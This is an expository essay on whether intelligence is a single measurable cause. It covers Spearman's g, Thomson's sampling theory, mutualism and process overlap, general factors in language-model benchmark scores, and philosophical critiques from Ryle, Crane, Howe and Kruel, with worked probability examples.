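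Charles Spearman, who described the pattern in 1904, attributed it to one underlying quantity, g, which he thought of as mental energy. Later psychologists have suggested that the cause is mental processing speed, working memory, brain size or the efficiency of neurons. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) reports ample evidence that such factors matter, but no agreement among psychologists that any one of them is the single cause.

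### The common-cause model

In its simplest form, the theory of g is an equation for each test:

score = loading × g + error.

Scores and g are in standard deviations from the average. The loading is the strength of the test's dependence on g, and the error covers everything else, including luck and skills that only this test requires. Suppose vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, number series 0.7 and shape rotation 0.6. Someone one standard deviation above average in g will on average score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 above the mean. If the errors are independent, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

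- vocabulary and number series: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- vocabulary and shape rotation: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- number series and shape rotation: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

Among people with the same g, the three tests would not correlate at all.

With three tests, the model has enough freedom to fit almost any set of positive correlations. A fourth test makes it easier to refute. If a memory test has a loading of 0.5, it should correlate with the others at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. The four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the two within-pair correlations should give the same product each time. In this example, 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168. Real test batteries usually break this rule because, for instance, vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more strongly with each other than with shape rotation. Most psychologists therefore add group factors,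 such as verbal and spatial ability, and place g above them to explain why they correlate.

### Does the model require something real?

Some researchers use the model but say that g is only a convenient summary. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that this is inconsistent. In the model, g is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from the pattern in the scores. Suppose an examiner concludes from a test that John is more intelligent than Jane. She can use the model to estimate how likely she is to be wrong, which makes sense only if there is a fact about which of them has more of the quantity. If intelligence were just the weighted sum of the scores, she could be wrong only by miscalculating the sum. Each set of questions would also define a different intelligence, so it would make no sense to give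 John and Jane different questions and place them on one scale, as adaptive tests do.

Borsboom and colleagues connect this to a distinction between two kinds of model. In a reflective model, such as the usual model of g, the latent variable causes the scores, as a dominant personality might lead someone to say she would make a good military leader. In a formative model, researchers compute the variable from the scores. Socioeconomic status, for example, combines income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise improves a person's status rather than resulting from it.

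This argument shows what users of the model are committed to, but not whether they are right. Borsboom and colleagues stress that a good fit can't prove that a latent variable exists. If people toss coins and a researcher treats the results as answers to test questions, the data fit a standard latent variable model perfectly, although no ability produced them. Nor can correlations show whether people differ by degree or by type. A model with five continuous personality factors implies the same correlations as one with six types of people.

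Borsboom and colleagues also doubt that g could explain what people usually want it to explain, as in the claim that Einstein could not have come up with E = mc² without his extraordinary intelligence. The usual model compares many people at one time, so it shows very little about what happens inside any of them. Suppose 70 per cent of people at the same level of intelligence answer a question correctly. Each of them may have a 70 per cent chance of getting it right, or 70 per cent of them may always get it right and the others never. The model fits both cases equally well. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that differences in g may cause differences in scores between people without g causing anything within a single person.

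Weinberger objected that a latent variable must be a cause within individuals if it is a cause at all. In his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom says the objection helps to spell out the strong assumptions behind latent variable models. The objection matters for defining intelligence because the teacher who says that his student solved nine problems "because she is intelligent" is explaining her performance, not the spread of marks in the class. If g is only a cause of differences between people, it can help to explain why she solved more problems than her classmates, but not how she solved any of the problems.

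### The same correlations without g

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the positive manifold doesn't require a general factor. On his theory, each test draws on a sample of many small, independent mental processes, and two tests correlate because their samples overlap. Suppose there are 10,000 processes, and the vocabulary test uses a random 6,400 of them, number series 4,900 and shape rotation 3,600. A person's score on a test is the sum of her levels on the processes it uses. If all the processes vary equally, the correlation between two tests is the number of processes they share, divided by the square root of the product of the number each uses. Vocabulary and number series will share about 3,136 processes, and √(6,400 × 4,900) is 5,600, so their correlation is 0.56. The same calculation gives 0.48 and 0.42 for the other two pairs, so all three correlations match those that g produced.

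Tests can correlate even if no single process is involved in all of them. If twenty tests each used a random half of 10,000 processes, they would correlate with each other at about 0.5, but the chance that all twenty shared even one process would be about 1 in 100.

Van der Maas and colleagues list three objections that Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised against the theory. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although they should use few processes. Some tests that seem unrelated correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, whereas damage to widely shared processes should impair many. These are good reasons to doubt that tests sample processes at random, but they don't rule out other kinds of overlap.

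Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, mutualism, in which abilities help each other grow. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child learn problem-solving strategies, and better strategies help her use her memory efficiently. The researchers compare the mind to a lake. If ecologists found that lakes with clean water also had more species of fish and plants, they would probably not look for a general lake factor, because they know that the parts of an ecosystem affect one another.

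The model is an equation for the growth of each mental process:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ,

where the sum runs over every process j other than i. The level of process i is xᵢ, and aᵢ sets how fast it grows. Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, perhaps because of the size or speed of the brain areas involved. Mᵢⱼ is the amount of help that process i gets from process j. The first part of the equation gives growth that starts fast and levels off, and the second part adds the help. Growth stops when

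xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

Suppose there are only two processes, memory and strategy, and each helps the other with a weight of 0.2. Ann and Ben both have a limit of 5 for strategy, but Ann's limit for memory is 10 and Ben's is 5. Ann's strategy levels off at 7.3 and Ben's at 6.25, so Ann is better at strategy only because she has a better memory. Across many such people, memory and strategy would correlate even if their limits were independent.

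Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each with 16 cognitive processes that grew towards a limit. When the limits were independent and the processes didn't help one another grow, the correlations between their final levels were close to zero. When the limits correlated at 0.5, as a theory of g might suggest, the final levels did too, and a one-factor model fitted well. When the limits were independent but every process helped every other with a weight of 0.05, the correlations were again close to 0.5 and a one-factor model again fitted well. This result held when about 5 per cent of the weights were negative. When processes helped one another more within four groups than between them, the simulation produced group factors with a general factor above them, as in real test batteries.

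The case with equal weights has an exact solution, in which each process levels off at (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits)/1.05. A person's sum is the same in all 16 of her equations, so it has the same mathematical role as g. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that such a sum predicts performance well, but they deny that it is a single underlying variable, because one person may have a high sum thanks to memory, another thanks to language, and a third because she has no weak points. They are right that the difference matters. Raising one limit by a point would raise that process by 1.14 and each of the others by 0.19, so the effect depends on which limit changes, whereas a cause like Spearman's g would act on every test directly.

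Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory is closer to Thomson's, but it specifies that the processes that overlap most are executive ones, which keep attention on the task and control what a person holds in mind. They act as a bottleneck. Someone who loses concentration on half the questions can't answer more than about half correctly in any test, so her verbal and spatial scores will be similar. Someone who never loses concentration will score as high as her verbal and spatial skills allow, and these may differ widely. The theory therefore explains why correlations between tests are weaker among people of high ability. It also explains why repeating digits backwards correlates more strongly with g than repeating them forwards, since doing it backwards takes more mental control. Kovacs and Conway don't equate the executive processes with g, because there are several and none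 has to be involved in every test.

### Intelligence as what the tests test

In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what the tests test. In *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) argue that he may have been right, although psychology students are soon taught that the definition is silly. If mutualism is true, there is no latent variable for an IQ test to measure, and the score is an index like the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which summarises share prices but doesn't make them rise.

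Under a formative model, the choice of tests is part of the definition of intelligence. While adding a good memory test to a battery measures the same g more precisely under a reflective model, here it creates a slightly different index, much as replacing a company creates a slightly different Dow. Batteries can then be compared only by how useful they are, for instance at predicting success in school or at work, and not by how close they are to true intelligence. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom would even consider including the number of books a person owns, if books help that person's abilities grow.

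The definition is less arbitrary than it sounds, because any two broad sets of positively correlated tests will rank people similarly. If we split the 16 processes of the mutualism simulation in half and add up the levels in each half, the totals correlate at about 0.89. A test of handwriting alone would be a bad intelligence test by this standard because it would predict little.

Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom don't extend the argument to everything that tests measure. They think working memory, for example, may well be a real cause that depends on identifiable brain processes. If so, the mechanism-based account of a student's success would refer to her memory, her vocabulary and how each improves the other, while her IQ would summarise the outcome. But their conclusion assumes that mutualism or something like it is true. The correlations can't establish this, because g would produce the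 same ones.

### Evidence that could separate the models

Some of the evidence for g doesn't distinguish between the theories. Krakauer mentions that g factors from different test batteries correlate at more than 0.95. This could be because the batteries detect the same thing, but in the mutualism simulation with equal weights, the general factors of the two halves would correlate perfectly, because the correlations are the same as those of a one-factor model.

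Another approach compares how well the models fit. A network model links the tests directly to each other and has no general factor. In 2020 Kees-Jan Kan and colleagues reanalysed data from the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test, and found that the results supported a network. The network from one sample also replicated in another, so they are less likely to have fitted noise. But a network can leave out weak links, whereas a factor model has to explain all the correlations through a few factors. A better fit may therefore show only that the factor model was too simple.

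Following people over time is more informative. If abilities help each other, people with larger vocabularies should later improve more at reasoning, and vice versa. A common cause with no links between abilities doesn't predict this. Researchers tested 785 people aged 14 to 25, many of them twice, about a year and a half apart, and found both effects. Mutualism explained the changes better than g did. The finding covers only two abilities over a short period, and something the researchers didn't measure, such as a habit of reading, might have improved both.

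Schooling seems to raise IQ scores, which allows a different kind of test. If it did so by raising g by half a standard deviation, scores for vocabulary, number series and shape rotation in the earlier example would rise by 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 standard deviations, in proportion to their loadings. If it taught specific skills, some scores would rise and others might not. Stuart Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary (2015) studied 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and took ten different cognitive tests at about 70. Controlling for intelligence at 11, they compared models in which education affected scores through g, affected particular scores directly, or did both. The model with only direct effects fitted best.

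This suggests that schooling can raise an IQ score without raising general intelligence, but it doesn't refute g, which may cause the correlations between tests even if schools can't change it. The result is also hard for mutualism to explain, since skills that improve at school should have helped other abilities grow over the following half-century. Van der Maas and colleagues could answer that the links between abilities are weak or matter mostly in childhood. The researchers didn't assign people to more or less schooling, so other differences between those people, such as the jobs their education led to, may account for part of the pattern.

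Some recent defenders of g accept part of the formative view. In *More than "just 1 g"?*, Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) begin with a puzzle about fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge a person has built up. As a group factor, fluid intelligence is often statistically indistinguishable from g, but the single tests with the highest loadings on g tend to be tests of crystallised intelligence, such as vocabulary. Sarraf and colleagues point out that the most thorough test of a common explanation, that people acquire knowledge by investing their fluid intelligence in learning, didn't support it.

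They propose two kinds of g. One is formative, arises at the level of single tests and belongs mostly with crystallised intelligence. The other is reflective, belongs with fluid intelligence and sits above the first. When they analysed networks of 12 tests each, the crystallised tests formed the more tightly connected network, as the proposal predicts. They also combined four large genetic studies and found that genetic influences bypassing the higher factor were stronger for crystallised tests than for fluid ones. They describe the evidence for the lower, formative g as weak but discernible.

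That evidence mostly concerns the formative g, which critics of g already accept. The case for the reflective g depends largely on g being nearly identical to the fluid factor. But Sarraf and colleagues describe fluid intelligence as a cluster that includes working memory, other executive functions and abstract reasoning. If the processes in that cluster affect many tests, it is hard to distinguish from Kovacs and Conway's bottleneck.

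### A general factor in language models

Researchers have recently applied the same methods to AI, testing language models instead of people and using benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) instead of mental tests. The general factor is usually stronger than in humans. Krakauer found that one component explained 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, obtained 79 per cent for 96 configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reported almost 70 per cent.

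In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning, in the results of 60 models on 44 tasks. The number of factors depends partly on the rule for deciding when to stop adding them. Maimon and colleagues looked for factors that each accounted for more variation than a single task would, and for enough of them to cover 85 per cent of the total variation. Zhu kept only factors stronger than those in random data of the same size, and only one passed. Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

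The dominance of the first factor also depends on how the scores are treated. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 19 sets of reasoning problems and found one dominant factor, with 72 per cent of the variation that the factors explained. When he allowed for scores flattening out near the top and bottom of the scale, he instead found two factors of similar size, with 41 and 37 per cent. In Zhu's data, a similar correction made the first factor even more dominant.

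A strong first factor may arise only because some models are bigger or newer than others. Sixteen-year-olds tend to beat six-year-olds at both arithmetic and vocabulary, so a sample of children of mixed ages would show a general factor even if the two skills were unrelated among children of the same age. Similarly, models with more parameters or later release dates tend to be better at nearly everything. Three of the analyses tried to remove this effect.

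| Analysis | Adjusted for | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Model size | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of all variation | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of the variation the factors explain | 74.5% | 59.6% |

Much of the common pattern remained in all three. Zhu's estimate is imprecise, since the 95 per cent interval for the change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

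Shared training data could produce some of what is left. Companies train their models on overlapping text from the internet, and a model trained on more or better text will probably answer more questions correctly in chemistry, law and history. Some of that text may contain the test questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) warns that a model trained on an exam's questions doesn't show the kind of intelligence that a person shows by passing the exam for the first time. Companies also tune their models for the best-known benchmarks, so a company that does more of this may raise many scores together.

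Training language models with more computation and data improves their performance on many tasks, so researchers know of a common cause in these models, while psychologists know of none in humans. But this cause needn't be a general ability. Extra training might strengthen many separate skills, just as a richer school might have better teachers in every subject. Benchmark scores would correlate whether training improved one general ability or many separate ones. To tell which, we would need to know whether the tasks use the same mechanisms inside the model.

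Krakauer looks for this structure by subtracting the first component from the scores and correlating the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten, which he takes as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the general one. The average is weak evidence for this because the five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the first component. Each model's remainders therefore have to add up to nearly zero, which alone makes the average correlation about −0.25. The positive correlations are more interesting, such as 0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and 0.53 between school arithmetic and programming. Krakauer also reports that the general factor weakened after reasoning models arrived in late 2024, from 92 to 64 per cent on four benchmarks, but the later figure comes from only four models.

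Zhu has better evidence that a single number leaves out some information. He left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of paid work and tool use, the average of the other scores explained 77 per cent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 per cent. The improvement is small, and it reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, although these predicted less well overall. A single index therefore summarises these models well, though probably not completely.

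### Generality without a general ability

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, think evaluators of AI should measure generality and stop trying to measure intelligence. They separate three assumptions, generality, stability and realism, and argue that only generality is necessary. Generality means judging a system by how well it does across a wide range of tasks. Stability means that a fixed set of tasks can represent its ability. Realism means that a property called intelligence underlies its performance.

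Their definition of generality is the average of f(t), the system's performance on task t, over tasks drawn from some distribution Q. To express realism about intelligence, they replace f(t) with gₜ(I), where I is a list of k numbers that represents the system's intelligence and gₜ is a function that turns the list into performance on task t. They are clearly right that we can calculate the first average without believing that I exists. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is also an average that doesn't specify what produces the performance.

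However, realism by this definition has almost no content, because k can be any number. A system with a thousand unrelated skills satisfies the definition, because we can let I be the list of its thousand scores and let each gₜ return the score for its own task. Yet a realist would say that such a system has no general intelligence. The two averages are also equal, so realism defined this way can't be a rival to generality.

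Limiting k to 1 isn't enough to repair the definition. Scores of 0.83, 0.47 and 0.91 can be stored in the single number 0.834791, with each gₜ recovering its score from two of the digits. A realist also has to restrict the functions, for instance by requiring that a higher I never means worse performance on any task. With one number and that restriction, realism makes the risky prediction that, apart from chance, no system that beats another at chess should lose to it at translation. Spearman's equation makes a weaker claim because its error term leaves room for specific skills, but the pattern of correlations can still refute it. Dhar and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to either of these versions.

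Dhar and colleagues support their argument with a thought experiment about three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises average performance over all three sports, and her robot learns a representation that transfers between them. The second trains only for handball and badminton, so his robot fails at polo. The third assumes that there is an "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports impose incompatible design requirements, which no finite list of numbers can capture. They conclude that generality needs neither of the other assumptions.

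The example assumes what it is meant to show. The first robot also stores what it has learned in a finite list of numbers, so if no such list could serve all three sports, it would fail too. If one could, the third engineer could use the same one. The second robot fails only because its engineer left out polo, and the first might do just as badly at rowing, which isn't one of the three sports. Realism is also a claim about what explains success, so it doesn't commit an engineer to any particular training method.

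Dhar and colleagues' second measure of generality has a different problem, which is that it can rate a weaker system as more general than a stronger one. They point out that two systems can have the same average although one fails only on easy tasks and the other only on hard ones. They therefore arrange tasks by difficulty, calculate how widely a system's successes spread along that scale, and define generality as 1 divided by the spread. Suppose one system solves every task up to difficulty 2 and none beyond, while another solves every task up to difficulty 8. By their formula, the weaker system is eight times as general as the stronger one, because its successes lie closer together. The measure may be useful for comparing systems of similar ability, but it can't replace a measure of ability.

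They also report that the models that score best on the ARC puzzles are not consistently the ones people prefer on LMArena, a site where users compare answers. This is a good reason not to rely on ARC alone when choosing a model, but it is weak evidence against realism, because general intelligence could exist even if one test measures it badly, and other benchmarks do correlate strongly.

Dhar and colleagues' best argument appeals to Occam's razor. Performance on different tasks may correlate because the tasks make overlapping demands and because learners share inductive biases, or built-in preferences for some solutions over others. If so, we don't need to add intelligence as a further cause. Thomson made much the same kind of argument in reply to Spearman. But a bias that helps with nearly every task, such as a preference for simple patterns, would itself be a good candidate for what realists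 call general intelligence. Occam's razor supports Dhar and colleagues only if the correlations come from many biases that each help with a few tasks, and we can't determine whether they do from benchmark scores alone.

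## Intelligence as only a label, and whether the word explains success

Tim Crane, a philosopher of mind at Central European University in Vienna, thinks "intelligence" doesn't refer to something scientists can find, although psychologists who look for a cause behind test scores assume it might. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, he tells Arnold (2026) that intelligence is an evaluative concept, like morality or rationality. People can think and act intelligently or unintelligently. Scientists can study the capacities people think with, such as memory and reasoning, but Crane sees no further question about what intelligence itself is.

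Crane's case is strongest when he is read against the many standards people use for intelligence. Someone who is poor at mathematics and logic may understand other people very well, and we call that emotional intelligence. Whether a remark was emotionally intelligent depends on the situation, and nobody expects to discover a hidden nature that all such remarks share. In his view, researchers who equate intelligence with IQ have made a "narrow stipulation" rather than a discovery. Hand raises the same objection to this definition as to Burt's, which is that many people say IQ tests measure intelligence badly, and everyone understands what they mean.

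Crane concludes that no single scale runs from a bacterium up to the philosopher David Chalmers, and that there is no such thing as superintelligence. His conclusion about superintelligence doesn't follow. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who made the term well known, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. A system that beat the best people at proofs, military tactics and comforting a friend would qualify, even if nobody could say how to weigh those abilities against each other.

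An evaluative concept can also have a common cause behind it. What counts as a good knife depends on what people want from knives, but if a cook wants to slice tomatoes, a metallurgist can explain why some knives do it better. Likewise, we could fix a hundred standards of good thinking and ask whether one capacity helps people meet most of them. The answer would depend on evidence such as the correlations behind g, rather than on the meaning of "intelligent".

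### Ryle and the railways

Crane's view goes back to the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle attacked what he called the "intellectualistic legend", the idea that people act intelligently by means of a separate mental capacity. As the philosopher Nicholas Rescher explains, Ryle thought this idea led to a regress. Suppose a chess player moves intelligently because she first considers the principles of good play. She could consider them stupidly, by picking ones that don't apply to the position. To avoid this, she would first have to consider which principles to pick, and so on without end.

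The regress is a problem for any theory that explains intelligent acts by inner acts that themselves require intelligence, but not for a theory in which every step is simple enough for a machine. A chess program can list the legal moves, look a few turns ahead and add up the values of the pieces without having to choose a principle wisely. Ryle's argument is therefore a good reason to break the mechanism into simple steps, but not to stop looking for one.

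Ryle called intelligence "a certain dispositional excellence", as Curry (2021) notes in *Street Smarts*, by which he meant a tendency to think and act correctly. He denied that anyone could measure how much a person has. Course notes from the University of the West Indies (UWI) reproduce a passage in which he asks, "How much Efficiency is there in British Railways?" We can compare this year's punctuality, accident rates and timetables with last year's, or with Belgium's, but these comparisons don't add up to a total amount of efficiency. Nor can we say what fraction of the efficiency comes from public ownership and what fraction from electricity.

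This comparison assumes that punctual railways don't reliably have other strengths, such as fewer accidents and clearer timetables. If they did, people would start to look for a common cause, perhaps good management. Ryle was right that an individual who acts intelligently in one field need not do so in another, but across many people, those who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others.

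The UWI notes accept Ryle's point that the adverb "intelligently" is more basic than the noun, but deny that this rules out a general account. A quick marathon takes longer than a slow 1,000 metres, but in both cases "quick" means taking less time than is normal for that kind of race. It would be foolish to add up a runner's times over different distances, but one could put them on a common scale first. The notes favour Schwartz's account, on which people act intelligently when they use their skills effectively and efficiently, with a flexible plan. An intelligent person is then someone who tends to do many things in this way, just as a prudent person tends to act prudently but is occasionally rash.

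### Whose standards count

Curry agrees that calling someone intelligent is an evaluation, and asks whose standards it depends on. He discusses a study by the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko in Usenge, Kenya, where more than 95 per cent of the children have parasitic illnesses and many treat themselves and others with herbal remedies. The children's skill with these remedies didn't correlate with their abstract reasoning and correlated negatively with their English vocabulary, which they learn at school. Many families there put little value on Western schooling, and some people refuse to take studious children as apprentices.

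Curry imagines an uncle in Usenge who considers a child clever and a teacher from San Jose who doesn't. He defines intelligence as being comparatively good at solving the intellectual problems that the person judging thinks are worth solving, so the uncle and the teacher are both right. The child has the same abilities whatever anyone thinks of them, but the judge's values determine whether they count as intelligence. Curry draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that some patterns in behaviour are real even though people can detect them only by treating someone as an agent with beliefs and desires, which he called taking the "intentional stance".

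This explains why two people can agree about everything a child can do and still disagree about whether she is clever. Oddly, it also means that if every child in Usenge learned twice as many remedies, none would become more intelligent, because the definition is comparative.

The Usenge study also measured what the children had learned, not how easily they learn. Children who spend more time at school probably pick up more English and fewer remedies, which could by itself produce the negative correlation. A child who learned the remedies quickly might have learned English just as quickly, and Chollet would then say the uncle and the teacher were arguing about her skills, not her intelligence. Curry accepts that one mechanism, perhaps working memory, might underlie every kind of intelligence people recognise. He denies only that this mechanism is what makes them kinds of intelligence.

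### The dormitive virtue

In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), a candidate for a medical degree says that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep, and his examiners applaud. If "intelligent" means only "good at solving problems", then "she solved the problems because she is intelligent" explains no more than his answer does.

The psychologist Michael Howe argued in a 1988 article, "Intelligence as an explanation", that the word describes performance without explaining it. In *Can IQ change?*, Howe (1998) contrasted intelligence as "an abstract noun describing the state of being intelligent" with intelligence as an inherent quality that causes people to be intelligent. He thought a fixed IQ would make the idea of an inherent quality more credible, and he collected evidence that IQ isn't fixed. Adopted children, for example, can average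 about 20 IQ points more than their biological parents and siblings. Critics pointed to preschool programmes that had produced small or temporary gains. Howe replied that a typical early programme gave a child only about 180 hours of teaching, while a committed young musician needs about 3,000 hours to reach Grade Eight in the British music examinations.

Howe makes a good case that IQ can change, but this has little bearing on whether intelligence explains anything. Muscular strength also changes with training, and it still explains why one person can lift a piano and another can't.

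Sternberg replied in 1988 that Howe had neglected theories of the mental processes behind the scores. In Sternberg's own theory, people learn by selecting relevant information, combining it, and comparing it with what they already know. The UWI notes reprint a story he used to teach these skills, in which a woman who likes men with full heads of hair looks with disdain at her date's "phalacrosis". A reader who doesn't know the word can select the clue about hair, combine it with the disdain, and work out that phalacrosis is baldness. People who are good at this will acquire larger vocabularies, and vocabulary is one of the best single indicators of overall performance on intelligence tests.

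That would explain a high score, but the explanation refers to the three processes, and "intelligence" is at most a name for them. Sternberg later came closer to Howe's position. Curry quotes him as writing in 2018 that intelligence "really is nothing in particular", because people invented the construct to explain why some do better than others at certain tasks. Curry thinks this goes too far, since a pattern of problem-solving can be real even if people invented the category they put it in.

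Schools still use test scores as explanations. Gatley (2025), in *Education without intelligence*, describes tests that English schools give to new pupils to predict their exam grades. A provider of such tests suggests that the results can help teachers consider "Why does this pupil behave and perform in the way that they do?" A score may predict a pupil's grades well, but using it to answer that question is close to saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Gatley wants teachers to avoid the word "intelligence" much as they avoid "stupid", and instead to measure what pupils can do at a particular time.

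### Intelligence or magic

In *The Futility of Intelligence* (2012), Alexander Kruel made a similar complaint about predictions of what AI will do, adapting an essay in which Yudkowsky had criticised the word "emergence". He took the prediction that an AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and take over the world, deleted the reference to intelligence, and thought the prediction had lost nothing. He then replaced "intelligence" with "magic" in similar predictions and argued that they conveyed exactly as much as before.

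In a follow-up, *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'*, Kruel compared this use of the word to the scripts of *Star Trek*. According to Ron Moore, a former writer for the series, the writers wrote "tech" whenever they needed to resolve a plot, and consultants filled in the details. Kruel worried that nobody can estimate how large an AI's advantage will be from a word as vague as "intelligence".

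One of his readers replied that the deletion loses nothing only because the sentence already mentions nanotechnology. If the prediction is instead that the AI will take over by doing something no human can foresee, we need a word for whatever enables it to find the few unforeseeable actions that would work, since most wouldn't. A commenter on another post, *against intelligence*, suggests replacing "intelligence" with the ability to search a large pool of strategies and select a good one.

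Unlike magic, that ability has limits, because a search can't find a strategy that doesn't exist. Another of Kruel's readers gave the example of draughts, which ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. Anyone who looked up a perfect strategy and followed it could therefore draw with a superintelligence, however intelligent it was. Calling the machine "magic" instead would not rule out its winning.

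Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, compared "intelligent" with "fast". If someone says a cheetah won a race because it is fast, we learn that it didn't win because it had a head start, it cheated or the other animals weren't trying. Similarly, saying that the Confederate general Robert E. Lee won his battles because he was intelligent rules out luck, greater numbers and better weapons. Alexander thought that an explanation is empty when it explains something by something else on the same level, but that it needn't go down to the lowest level. We could explain the cheetah's speed by its muscles, or Lee's intelligence by his brain, but we don't always have to.

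The reader who gave the example of draughts thought Kruel had overreached but Alexander had missed part of Kruel's point. Anyone simulating a battle can enter the number of troops and the rate of fire, but it is much harder to enter tactical ability, which we could measure only by having generals fight one another repeatedly. The reader suspected that people treat "being smarter" as a basic property when it is a summary of having got many details right. An engineer building an intelligent machine has to supply those details, and then there is nothing else to add. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* similarly warns that it is easy to collapse many different abilities into "it's intelligent".

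Speed, like intelligence, is a summary, but it can still explain success. An engineer who built a cheetah out of muscle and bone wouldn't have to add speed at the end, and it would still be true that the cheetah won a race because it was fast. The more serious difference between speed and intelligence is that we can time a cheetah the day before the race, but we have no comparable way to measure a general's intelligence before a battle.

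### Four battles in a row

Suppose a general wins four battles in which the two sides were evenly matched, and we want to know whether he is skilled or lucky. To keep the calculation simple, assume that skilled generals always win such battles and that all others win half of them. An unskilled general then has a 1 in 16 chance of winning all four. If p is the proportion of generals who are skilled, the probability that this one is skilled is

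p ÷ [p + (1 − p)/16].

If half of all generals are skilled, this comes to 16/17, or about 94 per cent. If only one in a hundred is, it comes to about 14 per cent, and luck is a much better explanation.

| Proportion of skilled generals | After 4 wins | After 5 wins | After 10 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 24% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 51% |

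In a well-known story, the physicist Enrico Fermi makes this point to General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project. Groves says that a great general is one who has won five battles in a row, and that about three in a hundred are great. Fermi answers that luck alone would give one general in 32 such a record, or about 3 per cent. If one general in a hundred really did win every battle, the figure would be about 4 per cent, and Groves's estimate was hardly precise enough to distinguish the two cases.

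Real skill is usually less decisive and so harder to detect. *our work is low skill expression*, a 2026 post, estimates that a strong poker professional's edge over a competent player is about 5 per cent of the money wagered, and that luck outweighs skill below roughly 100,000 hands. If a skilled general wins 55 per cent of even battles instead of all of them, and one general in a hundred has this skill, four victories raise the probability that he is skilled only from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would typically take about 1,500 battles.

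A better method is to look for evidence other than the victories. Kruel's readers suggested finding out how well the general plays chess and war games, what other generals think of his tactics, and whether his predictions come true. Suppose he predicts before each of the four battles which of eight mountain passes the enemy will use, and is right every time. Someone guessing at random would do this once in 4,096 attempts. If one general in a hundred is skilled and always knows the pass, and the rest guess, the probability that this general is skilled is now about 98 per cent. We can then explain his victories by his skill, because the victories are no longer our only evidence for it.

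### When the word explains

These cases suggest four conditions under which "because it is intelligent" explains a success. The phrase should rule out other explanations, as "fast" rules out a head start. Someone should be able to measure the intelligence separately from that success, as with the general's predictions. The intelligence should carry over to new tasks, since otherwise a narrower phrase such as "good at cavalry battles" would explain just as much. It should also have a basis that scientists could discover.

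Nobody has to know the basis yet. One of Kruel's readers observed that before modern chemistry, people could describe iron ore only as a rock that looked a certain way and yielded iron. Chemists later explained why it does. The dormitive virtue had a similar history. Chemists isolated morphine from opium in the early nineteenth century, and researchers later found the brain receptors it acts on. So Molière's candidate was right to attribute the effect to the opium and not, say, to the wine taken with it, but wrong to think he had fully explained it.

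A measure can meet the other conditions without having a single basis. The health index that Turkheimer imagined for Genetics and Human Agency could rule out luck, come from last year's measurements and predict how well people survive a new disease. But one person might score highly because of her lungs and another because of her blood pressure. "She survived because her index is high" would then be a shallow explanation, but not an empty one.

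The table applies the conditions to each of the definitions.

| Definition | Rivals it rules out | Can we measure it apart from the success? | Does it carry over to new tasks? | Basis to discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success across environments (Legg and Hutter) | Luck | Yes, in other environments | On average | None assumed |
| Optimisation power (Yudkowsky) | Luck, given enough trials | Not for a single result | Only if the system succeeds in many domains | None assumed |
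| Learning much from little (Chollet) | Stored answers, huge amounts of training data | Yes, on other tasks | Yes | Left open |
| Adapting with limited knowledge and time (Wang) | Complete knowledge, unlimited time | Partly, by inspecting the system | Probably | A principle shared by minds and machines |
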